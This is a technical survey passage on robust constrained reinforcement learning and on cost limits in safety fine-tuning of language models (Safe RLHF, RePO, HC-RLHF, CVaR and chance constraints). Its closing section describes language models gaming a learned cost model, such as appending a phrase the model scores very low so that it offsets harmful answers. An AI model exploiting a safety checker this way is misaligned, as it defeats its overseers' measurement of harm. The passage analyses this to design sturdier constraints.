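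## Limits that must hold when the environment differs from the model

Even an exact estimate of a policy's cost applies only to the environment in which the designer measured it. Forklift traffic can grow after the tests, tires wear down, and simulators leave things out. An agent whose measured cost is already at the limit will exceed it if any of these differences raises the cost.

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot believes that the fast route leads to a crash 5% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. The policies that were optimal under a limit of 25 then perform as follows:

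| Limit | Share of fast trips | If 5% is right | If the truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | Average cost 25 | Average cost 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.5% | CVaR 25 | CVaR 50 |
| Chance, δ = 5% | 100% | 5% of episodes over | 10% of episodes over |

Each policy exceeds its own limit by a factor of two. The CVaR limit allows far fewer fast trips than the average limit, but it leaves no more room for error in the crash probability.

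### One limit for many environments

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) identifies a primary weakness of the standard solution methods for CMDPs, which is that they assume exact knowledge of the costs and transition probabilities. A robust CMDP drops this assumption for the transition probabilities. The designer chooses an uncertainty set U, a collection of environments that might turn out to be the real one, and the problem becomes:

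maximize the lowest value of E_P[R] over all P in U, subject to E_P[C] ≤ d for every P in U.

Here E_P is the average when the transition probabilities are P. The policy must meet the limit in every environment in the set, and its score is its lowest return across those environments.

In the route example, suppose the designer knows only that the crash probability is between 2% and 10%. Five crashes in 100 test trips would support a range about that wide. The robot earns 14 on the fast route whether or not it crashes, so the uncertainty affects only the cost. In the worst case, a crash probability of 10%, a fast trip costs 100 on average, and taking the fast route with probability p costs 100p on average. The limit of 25 allows p = 25%, for an average reward of 11.

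| True crash probability | Cost, half-and-half policy | Cost, robust policy | Best reward if the designer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 5 | 14 |
| 5% | 25 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 10% | 50 | 25 | 11 |
| 20% | 100 | 50 | 10.5 |

The robust robot earns 11 in every row, and the half-and-half robot earns 12. If 5% was correct, the robust robot gave up one unit of reward and used only half of its allowance. The last row is outside the set, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

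Chance and CVaR constraints also have robust versions. If the constraints must hold at every crash probability up to 10%, a chance constraint with δ = 5% allows fast trips in half of all episodes, and a CVaR limit of 25 allows them in 1.25%.

Some researchers find it too restrictive to require the limit to hold in every environment. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* describes an alternative that treats the model's parameters as random and requires the limit to hold with high probability. If the crash probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 2% and 10%, and the average limit has to hold with 90% probability, the robot can take the fast route 27% of the time instead of 25%. The gain is small here because the robot must still allow for crash probabilities up to 9.2%, which is close to the maximum of 10%.

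### Building the set

The simplest uncertainty set gives each transition probability an interval, as in the route example. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also allows dependencies between the probabilities, such as one always being twice another.

Another common method includes every environment within some distance ρ of a nominal model, usually the simulator. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, list three popular distances between distributions. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Relative entropy is the measure behind EVaR. The χ² distance uses squared differences in probability.

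The choice matters most for events that the nominal model considers impossible or very rare. With a nominal crash probability of 5% on the fast route, a total variation of 0.05 and a relative entropy of about 0.021 both allow a crash probability of up to 10%. On the slow route, where the nominal crash probability is zero, the two sets differ:

- The total variation set allows crashes on 5% of slow trips. Always taking the slow route then has a worst-case average cost of 50, and no policy meets the limit of 25.
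- The relative entropy set leaves the crash probability at zero, because it can't include an event that the nominal model rules out. If the nominal probability were one in a million, the set would allow about 0.3%.

The relative entropy set around a deterministic simulator contains only the simulator itself, however large the radius, so it gives a designer no protection when the environment differs from the simulator.

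### Picking the worst case state by state

Most methods assume that the set is rectangular, meaning the worst case for one state and action doesn't restrict the worst case for any other. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) describes this as a game against "nature", which can choose a different transition model from the set at every time step to hurt the agent.

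Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to calculate. The best worst-case return V(s) from each state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over P in U(s,a) of Σ_{s′} P(s′)·V(s′) ],

where U(s,a) is the set of possible next-state distributions for one state and action. Each minimum is a small problem that doesn't depend on the choices made elsewhere. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the theory, shows that value iteration and policy iteration, the usual ways of solving an ordinary MDP, still converge.

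Without such structure, the problem can become intractable. Suppose the robot passes five junctions and turns left or right at each. Today's forklifts are either all in the left aisles or all in the right ones, and meeting one costs 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 at the five junctions in order. Any route's costs in the two environments add up to 30, so its worst case is at least 15. The robot can reach 15 by turning left at the first two junctions and right at the others. In general, deciding whether such an even split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this argument to prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with only two possible environments.

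A robot that tosses a coin at each junction also has an average cost of 15, so this example is hard only for deterministic policies. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, use another construction to prove that the problem is also hard in general for randomized policies. Even finding an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard when the set is a finite list of environments.

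Making the set rectangular removes the difficulty, but it also lets the opponent put the forklifts wherever the robot goes, so every deterministic or random policy has a worst-case cost of 30. The designer would conclude that the clever route is no better than always turning left, although its worst-case cost is half as large across the environments that can actually occur.

Kitamura and colleagues describe two weaker assumptions. Under s-rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately for each state but must choose for all of that state's actions together. At each junction it therefore commits to a side before the robot turns, so the coin-tossing robot's worst-case average cost is 15 again. Under r-rectangularity, a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, and the opponent varies each factor separately. For example, a slippery floor would make the robot slip more often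 in every aisle. Both assumptions still allow efficient calculation. Rectangularity makes no difference in the route example because it has only one uncertain probability.

### Why Lagrangian methods lose their guarantee

Fixing a multiplier λ turns an ordinary CMDP into an MDP with reward r − λc. This reduction can fail in a robust CMDP, because the environment that is worst for the return may not be the worst for the cost. The linear program for ordinary CMDPs also relies on each policy having a single occupancy measure, but in a robust CMDP a policy's occupancy measure changes with the environment.

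According to *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024), dynamic programming solves robust problems without constraints and linear programming solves constrained problems without robustness, but neither method handles both. Linear programs also exist for robust problems without cost limits, as in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

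Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a small example with a positive duality gap, which can be read as a robot that needs to recharge. The robot earns 1 for each step at work and nothing at the charger, from which it always returns to work at the next step. At work, it can carry on or try to reach the charger, and an attempt fails with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the robot's discounted time at the charger must be at least 0.1.

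The worst environment for the return is the one with a 25% failure rate, because successful attempts interrupt work. The worst environment for the charging requirement is the one with a 75% failure rate. Two policies show what goes wrong:

- A memoryless robot has to try for the charger on 42% of its steps at work. Its worst-case return is 1.727.
- Another robot draws lots once, at the start. With 45% probability it tries for the charger at every opportunity, and otherwise it never tries. It also just meets the requirement, and its worst-case return is 1.755.

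The dual problem also gives 1.755, so the gap for memoryless policies is about 0.03. In an ordinary CMDP the gap would be zero, because some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as the robot that draws lots. Here, matching that occupancy measure requires trying for the charger 42% of the time in one environment and 37% in the other, so no single memoryless policy can match it in both.

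(Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a requirement of 1, which no policy in their example can meet, since the most it can guarantee is 2/9. The formulas give a gap at the achievable requirement of 0.1 too, so their conclusion stands.)

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) recovers a zero duality gap by widening the class of policies. Ganguly and colleagues describe this class as an ensemble of the policies learned so far, from which one is drawn at random. This brings back the practical problem of storing every policy from training.

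A positive gap removes the standard proof that primal-dual training works, but, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that training will fail. Training can also get stuck when λ is held fixed. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) give a two-environment example where a small policy change that improves the objective in its worst environment raises the cost in the other by more. Policy updates then settle on a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would be better. With γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, each discounted total is at most 10, and the policy falls short of the best one by at least 1.7.

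### The epigraph method and its withdrawn proof

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) was among the first papers to combine constraints with robustness. It defined a policy's robust cost as its highest average total cost over the uncertainty set and required that cost to stay within a budget. Ma and colleagues call an early method of this kind heuristic because it puts robust values into the ordinary policy-update formula and ignores that the worst environment changes with the policy. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) corrected this with a robust primal-dual method but, according to Ma and colleagues, assumed strong duality.

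Kitamura and colleagues' 2024 paper avoided the multiplier altogether with the epigraph form. It turns the search for the best policy into a series of yes-or-no questions:

1. Guess a return y.
2. Look for the policy that minimizes the larger of two numbers, its worst-case shortfall from y and its worst-case excess over the cost limit.
3. If the minimum is zero or less, some policy earns y within the limit, so raise y. Otherwise lower it.

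In the robust route example, the shortfall is y − (10 + 4p) and the excess is 100p − 25. For y = 12, the larger of the two is at least about 0.96 for every p, so 12 can't be achieved. For y = 11, both are zero at p = 25%.

The method needs the second step to find the true minimum, but policy updates don't always find it. The paper claimed to prove that they do, and it now carries a notice at the top that its main result is incorrect. When two environments are equally bad for a policy, improving it in one may require the opposite change from improving it in the other. The average of the two slopes can then be zero, so the updates stop even if the policy is far from the best. The proof treated the average as if it came from a single environment.

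The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues gives an example with three states and two environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and another has 0.1. Every small change to the first policy makes it worse, and training that starts there stays close to it.

The paper also proves that deciding whether any policy meets all the limits of a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. The proof translates 3-SAT logic problems into robust CMDPs, with one cost limit for each clause. It therefore covers problems with many limits and doesn't settle how hard the question is with only one. The paper also identifies conditions under which policy updates do succeed, for example when every policy has exactly one worst environment. These results affect how hard it is to find the best policy that meets a robust limit, but they don't change the limit's definition.

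### Reducing whichever number is worse

Ganguly and colleagues propose robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), which also has no multiplier to learn and drops the epigraph method's search over y. They write the objective as a cost to minimize. For the warehouse robot this could be the reward it gives up, 14 minus what it earns. RNPG minimizes the larger of

J₀/λ and J₁ − d + ξ,

where J₀ is the worst-case total of the objective cost, J₁ is the worst-case total of the safety cost, λ is a large fixed number and ξ is a safety margin. (With several limits, the largest excess counts.) If the policy is well over the limit, the second number is larger, and otherwise the first is. The algorithm is:

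1. Start with a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Calculate J₀ and J₁, each in its own worst environment.
3. Pick the larger of J₀/λ and J₁ − d + ξ.
4. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by exp(−α·Q(s,a)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Q(s,a) is the total still to come of the number picked in step 3, in its worst environment, after taking action a in state s, and α is a step size.
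5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, and return the policy for which the larger number was smallest.

The warehouse robot starts with half of its trips on the fast route (p = 50%). With λ = 50 and ξ = 0, its excess cost of 25 is far larger than J₀/λ = 0.04, so the updates shift trips to the slow route. The two numbers become equal near p = 25%, where the updates begin to favor the fast route again. The minimum is at p = 25.06%, with a worst-case average cost of 25.06. Raising λ to 500 would reduce the excess cost from 0.06 to 0.006.

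Ganguly and colleagues prove two guarantees for RNPG. The first applies when the designer knows a margin ξ by which the best policy stays under the limit. After a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², RNPG returns a policy that stays within the limit and is within ε of the best return. The second does not require a margin, but the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, and the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁴. Halving ε takes 4 times as many rounds under the first and 16 times as many under the second. Only the second applies to the route example, because the best robust policy there has a cost of exactly 25 in the worst environment, which leaves no margin.

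Both guarantees rest on two further assumptions, both strong. The first requires that γ·P(s′|s,a) ≤ κ·P₀(s′|s,a) for some κ below 1, where P₀ is the nominal model. Ganguly and colleagues explain this as ruling out environments that include events the nominal model excludes, but it also means that no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, a nominal crash probability of 5% can rise only to about 5.05%, and it can double only if γ is below 0.5. The guarantees therefore don't cover the kind of error that started this discussion, except in tasks that discount the future very steeply. The assumption also excludes the hard cases in the NP-hardness proof when they have more than a few clauses, so the guarantees don't contradict that proof.

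The other assumption is that a single policy is best from every starting state for the combined problem. Even ordinary CMDPs often lack such a policy, as in the earlier two-state example. Ganguly and colleagues list relaxing both assumptions as future work and report that the algorithm performed well in experiments where they didn't enforce the first.

### Tests under changed dynamics

Ma and colleagues tested their method, rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), under a direct change in dynamics. RRPO also avoids a multiplier. When the policy breaks a cost limit, RRPO updates it to lower that cost, and when the return falls too far below the best found so far, RRPO updates the policy to raise the return. Otherwise it records the current policy as the new best.

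The agent had to cross a grid of four rows and six columns. A short path led past dangerous squares and a longer one avoided them. Entering a dangerous square or running off the grid incurred a cost of 1, and a dangerous square also sent the agent back to the start. The average discounted cost had to stay below 0.2. During training every move went as intended, but in the test environment the agent could slip on any move.

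Ordinary constrained training does not steer the agent away from the short path in this setup, because the path's cost is zero when the agent never slips. If the path passed three dangerous squares, with a 10% chance of slipping into each, the agent would enter dangerous squares about 0.37 times on average before reaching the target, nearly twice the limit. Ma and colleagues report that CRPO, a similar method without robustness, learned the short path, while RRPO learned the longer, safe one. They used a set that limits the size of changes in the probabilities and can include slips that never happened in training, which a relative entropy set would have excluded.

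More training shrinks the error in RRPO's guarantee only down to a floor proportional to the largest total variation distance between any two environments in the set. If crash probabilities in the set range from 2% to 10%, that distance is 0.08. The first version of the paper left out this floor, and Ma and colleagues credit the public review discussion with exposing the mistake.

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with the epigraph method on small benchmark problems. In one, a swimmer moves between six islands, and the water becomes more dangerous toward one end. Only RNPG found a policy that met the limit. In a randomly generated problem with 15 states and 20 actions, it also met the constraint and earned more than the epigraph method. It was much faster as well:

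| Problem | RNPG | Epigraph method, γ = 0.9 | Epigraph method, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six islands | 49 s | 191 s | 290 s |
| Random, 15 states | 78 s | 290 s | 453 s |

Most of the difference comes from the search over y, which repeats the whole policy search for each guess. The worst case is easy to calculate in these tiny problems. For a robot with a camera, the designer would also have to estimate the worst case from samples, which adds the errors described in the previous section.

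### What a CVaR limit already covers

A CVaR limit offers some robustness without an uncertainty set. Because CVaR is the worst-case average cost over reweighted episodes, a limit of 25 keeps the average cost within 25 in every environment where no episode is more than 1/β times as likely as in the model. With β = 5%, the robot takes the fast route in 2.5% of episodes. If every fast trip ended in a crash, 20 times the modeled rate, the robot's average cost would be 25, which is still within the limit.

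The limit protects the average in this way but not the CVaR itself, which doubled to 50 when the crash probability doubled. A designer who cares about the worst 5% of episodes in the real environment needs the robust version of the CVaR limit.

In the route example, a CVaR limit can replace the uncertainty set. The set's worst crash probability is 10%, twice the modeled 5%. A CVaR limit of 25 with β = 50% also protects against a doubling of the crash probability, and it allows the same 25% share of fast trips.

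The two approaches differ in longer tasks. Suppose a crash happens only if the robot slips twice in a row, with a 5% chance each time. If both slip probabilities double, the crash probability rises from 0.25% to 1%. This is a factor of four, which is more than a CVaR limit with β = 50% covers. An uncertainty set that allows the doubling at each step does cover it. However, the CVaR opponent can also reweight probabilities that the designer knows exactly, such as those of the robot's own coin tosses. With β = 1%, it could raise the share of episodes in which the robot takes the fast route from 2.5% to 12.5%.

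### Harms and environments left out

Neither approach protects against an environment the designer left out. Suppose the forklifts move to the slow route's aisle, where the model had no crashes. Slow trips now end in a crash 5% of the time, and fast trips never do. The average cost is now 25 for the half-and-half robot, 37.5 for the robust robot and 48.75 for the CVaR-limited robot, because the policies that were more cautious under the old model take the slow route more often.

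A harm missing from the cost function is even harder to guard against, because enlarging the set of environments doesn't help. Suppose the slow route passes a packing area where the robot sometimes bumps into people, and the cost function counts only collisions with forklifts. A bump then has a recorded cost of zero in every environment in the set. Switching from the half-and-half policy to the robust one raises the share of slow trips from 50% to 75%, so the robot bumps into people 1.5 times as often.

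## Average-harm limits in language model fine-tuning

Nobody can write a cost function that covers everything a language model might say, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people would find harmful and limit the average score it assigns. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which combines a CMDP with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fine-tuning a language model to give answers that people prefer. In each episode, the language model receives a prompt, writes one answer, and gets one reward and one cost for it.

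### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators say which of two answers they prefer overall. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, they have to weigh a detailed answer against a refusal on a single scale. Dai and colleagues instead had annotators mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often on the separate rankings (69% for helpfulness, 67% for safety) than on a combined one (62%).

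The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The harm rankings train a cost model, C, in the same way. Dai and colleagues also use the safe and unsafe labels to train C so that σ(C) is the probability that an answer is unsafe, with a hypothetical answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe having a cost of 0. A cost of 5 therefore means a 99.3% chance that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −10 means a chance of about 0.005%.

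Their stated goal was an almost-sure constraint, with C at most 0 for every answer to every prompt. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

The limit appears as a margin added to the average cost, which reverses the limit's sign. A further penalty based on relative entropy keeps the model close to its starting point.

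A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in Safety Gym. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to multimodal models, has a similar training process and uses this update:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·J,

where J is a moving average of the cost relative to the limit and α is a step size. Under this rule λ is always positive, but it changes by roughly α·λ²·J per update. A multiplier that has shrunk to 0.1 therefore recovers about 100 times more slowly than one at 1, which adds to the delays that make multipliers oscillate.

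### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to 53% of their test prompts. In each of three rounds, they collected answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

After the third round, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the final model's answers harmful. Human evaluators rated the model above Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. Of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, the extreme ones sacrificed helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 improved both less than the adjustable multiplier did.

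Newer models have replaced the ones in this study. Alpaca-7B is based on the first LLaMA model, and Dai and colleagues suggested moving to Llama 2. Work from 2025 and 2026 uses Llama 3 and Qwen models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which are still far smaller than the systems leading companies deploy.

A later test of Safe RLHF was also less favorable. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used other prompts to evaluate the published Alpaca-7B model trained with Safe RLHF. The cost model rated 9% of its answers unsafe, and GPT-4 rated 49% unsafe.

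### How safe answers pay for harmful ones

In Safety Gym the cost is never negative, so a safe step can't cancel an unsafe one that has already happened. A learned cost model gives safe answers negative costs, and these offset the positive costs of harmful answers. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and 98 answers have a cost of −1 while two have a cost of +49. The average is exactly 0, so the model meets a limit of 0. Other summaries of the same costs differ a lot:

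| Costs of 100 answers | Average | Average with negative costs set to 0 | Share above 0 | CVaR (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 at −1, two at +49 | 0 | 0.98 | 2% | 19 |
| 50 at −1, 50 at +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |

Under an average limit, making safe answers even safer allows more harmful ones. If the ordinary answers had a cost of −10 instead of −1, up to 16 of the 100 answers could have a cost of +49. Yet that drop might only mean that a polite answer about gardening had become even less likely to offend anyone.

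When a limit applies to average cost, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". For example, two answers that cost −10 and +5 average −2.5, but the second is almost certainly harmful. The researchers also fine-tuned a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost made it no safer, as expected, because the multiplier λ shrinks once the average is below the limit.

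Whether a model meets an average-harm limit also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose its answers have an average cost of +9 on hostile prompts and −1 on everyday ones. It meets a limit of 0 if one prompt in ten is hostile, but if one in five is hostile, its average cost rises to +1. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix before each round, which in effect changed how strict the limit was.

### Calculating the multiplier in advance

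Some successors change how training finds λ and leave the limit on the average as it is. They use the relative entropy penalty, which makes the best policy for any λ easy to write down. If the penalty has weight τ and π_ref is the starting model, the best policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x)·exp((R − λC)/τ).

Substituting this into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

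g(λ) = τ·E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp((R − λC)/τ) ] ] + λd,

where E_ref is an average over the starting model's answers to a prompt. A developer can estimate g from those answers alone and search for the λ that minimizes it, without training a new model for each value. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) does this in two stages, first finding the best λ from an explicit dual function and then running one ordinary round of fine-tuning with that λ fixed.

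The relative entropy penalty also removes the tie in the route example. Suppose the warehouse robot's starting policy takes the fast route on 80% of trips, and τ is 1. Under the average limit of 25, the best multiplier is (4 + ln 4)/50, or about 0.108. At that value the half-and-half mixture is the only best policy, so there are no tied policies to oscillate between. The estimate of g is weak when the constrained policy favors answers that the starting model rarely gives, because a sample of the starting model's answers will contain few of them.

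*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) factors exp((R − λC)/τ) into exp(R/τ)·exp(−λC/τ). A developer can therefore fine-tune the model first for helpfulness and then for safety, and with the right λ this gives the same optimal policy as fine-tuning for both at once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead keeps the model's weights fixed and trades off helpfulness against safety while the model generates its answer.

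These methods avoid an oscillating multiplier, but their limit still allows the 98 safe answers to pay for the two harmful ones.

### Counting only positive costs

Rectified policy optimization (RePO), by Peng and colleagues, replaces C in the constraint with max(C, 0), so safe answers have zero cost and can't offset unsafe ones. In their two-answer example, this changes the average from −2.5 to 2.5. Requiring the rectified average to be 0 is the same as requiring every answer to have a cost of at most 0, which was the original goal of Safe RLHF.

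In each batch, the model trains for helpfulness alone on its safe answers and for helpfulness minus λ times the cost on its unsafe ones. After each batch, λ increases by an amount proportional to the average rectified cost, up to a cap. Because a rectified cost is never negative, λ never decreases. If every batch contains some unsafe answers, λ reaches the cap and stays there. From then on, RePO applies a fixed penalty to unsafe answers, which a large enough reward can outweigh, as with the finite penalty in Sauté RL.

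Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and stepwise alignment. In the table, "reward" is the change in average helpfulness score from the starting model.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | Stepwise | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
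| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | Stepwise | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama shows how safe answers can offset unsafe ones in an average. Its average cost is almost 7 below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers are unsafe by the cost model's standard. Stepwise alignment did not bring the same model's average cost below zero, which is a risk when a developer fixes λ beforehand and chooses the wrong value.

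RePO had the most safe answers in both halves of the table, but the reason is less clear. The share of safe answers follows the average cost closely in all eight rows. RePO on Llama and Safe RLHF on Alpaca have almost the same average cost (−12.43 and −12.50) and share of safe answers (91.5% and 90.6%). Part of RePO's advantage may come from lowering the average cost, which a stricter average limit might also have done.

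### Testing the model before release

A training run may also end with an average cost above the limit, and the batch averages it used are noisy. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which has two safeguards:

- During training, the limit applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which makes the limit deliberately pessimistic.
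- After training, the model answers a separate set of prompts. If an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit, the method returns the model, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the probability of the method returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the average cost in the test is normally distributed and that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in training. They point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and leave such shifts to future work.

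In 30 trials with δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. By the rule of three, this is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Every trained model also passed the safety test, so the trials don't measure how well the test catches an unsafe one. Another experiment ran HC-RLHF and a second method once at each of several limits from 0 down to −12. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

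The guarantee is for the average cost, so low-cost answers can still offset very harmful ones. In the example with 100 answers, the standard deviation of the cost is 7. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 10%, the confidence bound adds about 0.14 to the average. If the 98 ordinary answers cost −1.15 instead of −1, the model passes the test with its two very harmful answers unchanged.

The training limit is stricter because it penalizes a wide spread of costs. With the settings that Chittepu and colleagues recommend and a batch of 64 answers, the ordinary answers would need costs of about −6.5 to offset the same two harmful ones.

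### Training on the worst answers

A CVaR objective leaves less room for offsetting because only the worst outcomes count. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) trains a model on the lowest-reward answers in each batch. Training starts with full batches so that the model also learns from good answers, then steadily reduces the share used to a chosen level, such as 40%. The method needs no separate cost model, but it sets no limit, so a developer can't specify in advance how bad the worst answers may be.

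Researchers tested the risk-averse method on GPT-2 by asking the model to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.47 after supervised fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 with the risk-averse method. The spread between the three training runs was about 0.4 to 0.5, so the gain is only moderately clear. Results on two toxicity tasks were in the same direction. These scores are averages over difficult prompts and don't show how bad the worst answers to those prompts were. The risk-averse method also made the text slightly less fluent, with a perplexity of 47.4 compared with 44.3 for ordinary RLHF (lower is better).

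*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single policy that takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can change the level after training instead of fixing it during training.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, usually the model before fine-tuning. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. It adds up the gaps at the ranks where the new model has the lower cost and requires the total to be at least κ. Giving more weight to the highest ranks focuses the comparison on the worst answers. They report that RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts, while remaining competitive on helpfulness.

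However, the total leaves out the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model has the 98 answers at −1 and two at +49. If fine-tuning lowers the 98 to −3 and raises the two to +99, the total is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96, the same as if the two harmful answers had not changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not guarantee that the new model is better at every rank. Giving more weight to the highest ranks reduces this problem, since improvements on ordinary answers then count for little or nothing.

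### A limit on the share of safety failures

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can undo its earlier safety training. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use a chance constraint to limit this. They keep a set of prompts with safe answers and measure Δ, the fall in each answer's log-probability since fine-tuning began. At most 5% of the examples may have Δ above 0.1, which is a fall of about 10% in the probability itself.

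Since a count of violations has no useful slope, they replace it with a ramp like the one behind the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With their settings, the ramp is 0 for any Δ at or below 0 and reaches 1 at 0.1, so the constraint becomes

average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

This is a rectified average, so examples that improve can't offset those that get worse. It is also the Rockafellar–Uryasev condition with ν = 0, so it guarantees that the CVaR of Δ over the worst 5% of examples is at most 0.1. The method, which Entesari and Fazlyab describe as a chance constraint, therefore limits how large the worst failures are as well as how many failures occur.

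Their training method recalculates the multiplier at every step from the current gradients of the task loss and the constraint, and changes the update only as much as the constraint requires. Because the multiplier doesn't accumulate excess cost from earlier steps, the method avoids the main cause of oscillation in ordinary Lagrangian training. The multiplier still depends on small, noisy batches, so they suggest adding a safety buffer.

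The experiments covered three models and three tasks. In the main tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. A separate classifier then scored the models' answers to 700 new harmful prompts. On a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 35% of the prompts before fine-tuning, 55% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34% after fine-tuning with the constraint. The 90th percentile of the harm score was 0.74, 0.89 and 0.73, respectively.

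The larger Qwen-3.5-9B also kept its original share of harmful answers, about 54% to 55%. But its 90th-percentile harm rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task. Average harm or a count of harmful answers alone might not have shown these rises, which are only slightly larger than the spread between training runs.

The constraint can only preserve the starting model's level of safety. In the Llama tests, the starting model gave harmful answers to 79% of the prompts, and the constrained version did so at about the same rate. The constraint also applies only to stored answers, not to those the current model generates, although Entesari and Fazlyab propose extending it to those.

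### When the learned cost is wrong

Methods that use a cost model depend on its accuracy. The cost models of Dai and colleagues ranked pairs of answers correctly 70% to 76% of the time. They classified answers as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds, whose prompts included successful attacks.

A cost model with 86% accuracy is poor at finding rare harms. If 2% of a language model's answers are harmful and the cost model misclassifies 14% of both safe and harmful answers, it flags about 15% of all answers, and nearly nine in ten of those are safe.

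Training can also exploit errors in the cost model, since it favors any answer with a low cost score, even a mistaken one. Peng and colleagues note that language models can learn to write meaningless text that scores well, and they rescale the training signals to reduce this. In their tests on Alpaca, the cost model rated Safe RLHF ahead of stepwise alignment (90.6% safe compared with 80.7%), while GPT-4 rated it behind (51.2% compared with 59.5%). GPT-4 scored answers to a different set of prompts, which may explain some of the reversal. But exploitation is also a plausible cause, because Safe RLHF trained against a cost model, while stepwise alignment learned directly from preference data.

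Offsetting makes exploiting the cost model more harmful. If a language model learns a stock phrase that the cost model scores at −30, it can add the phrase to its answers to easy prompts, and those negative costs offset harmful answers elsewhere. Under rectified costs, the phrase helps meet the limit only in answers that would otherwise cost more than 0.

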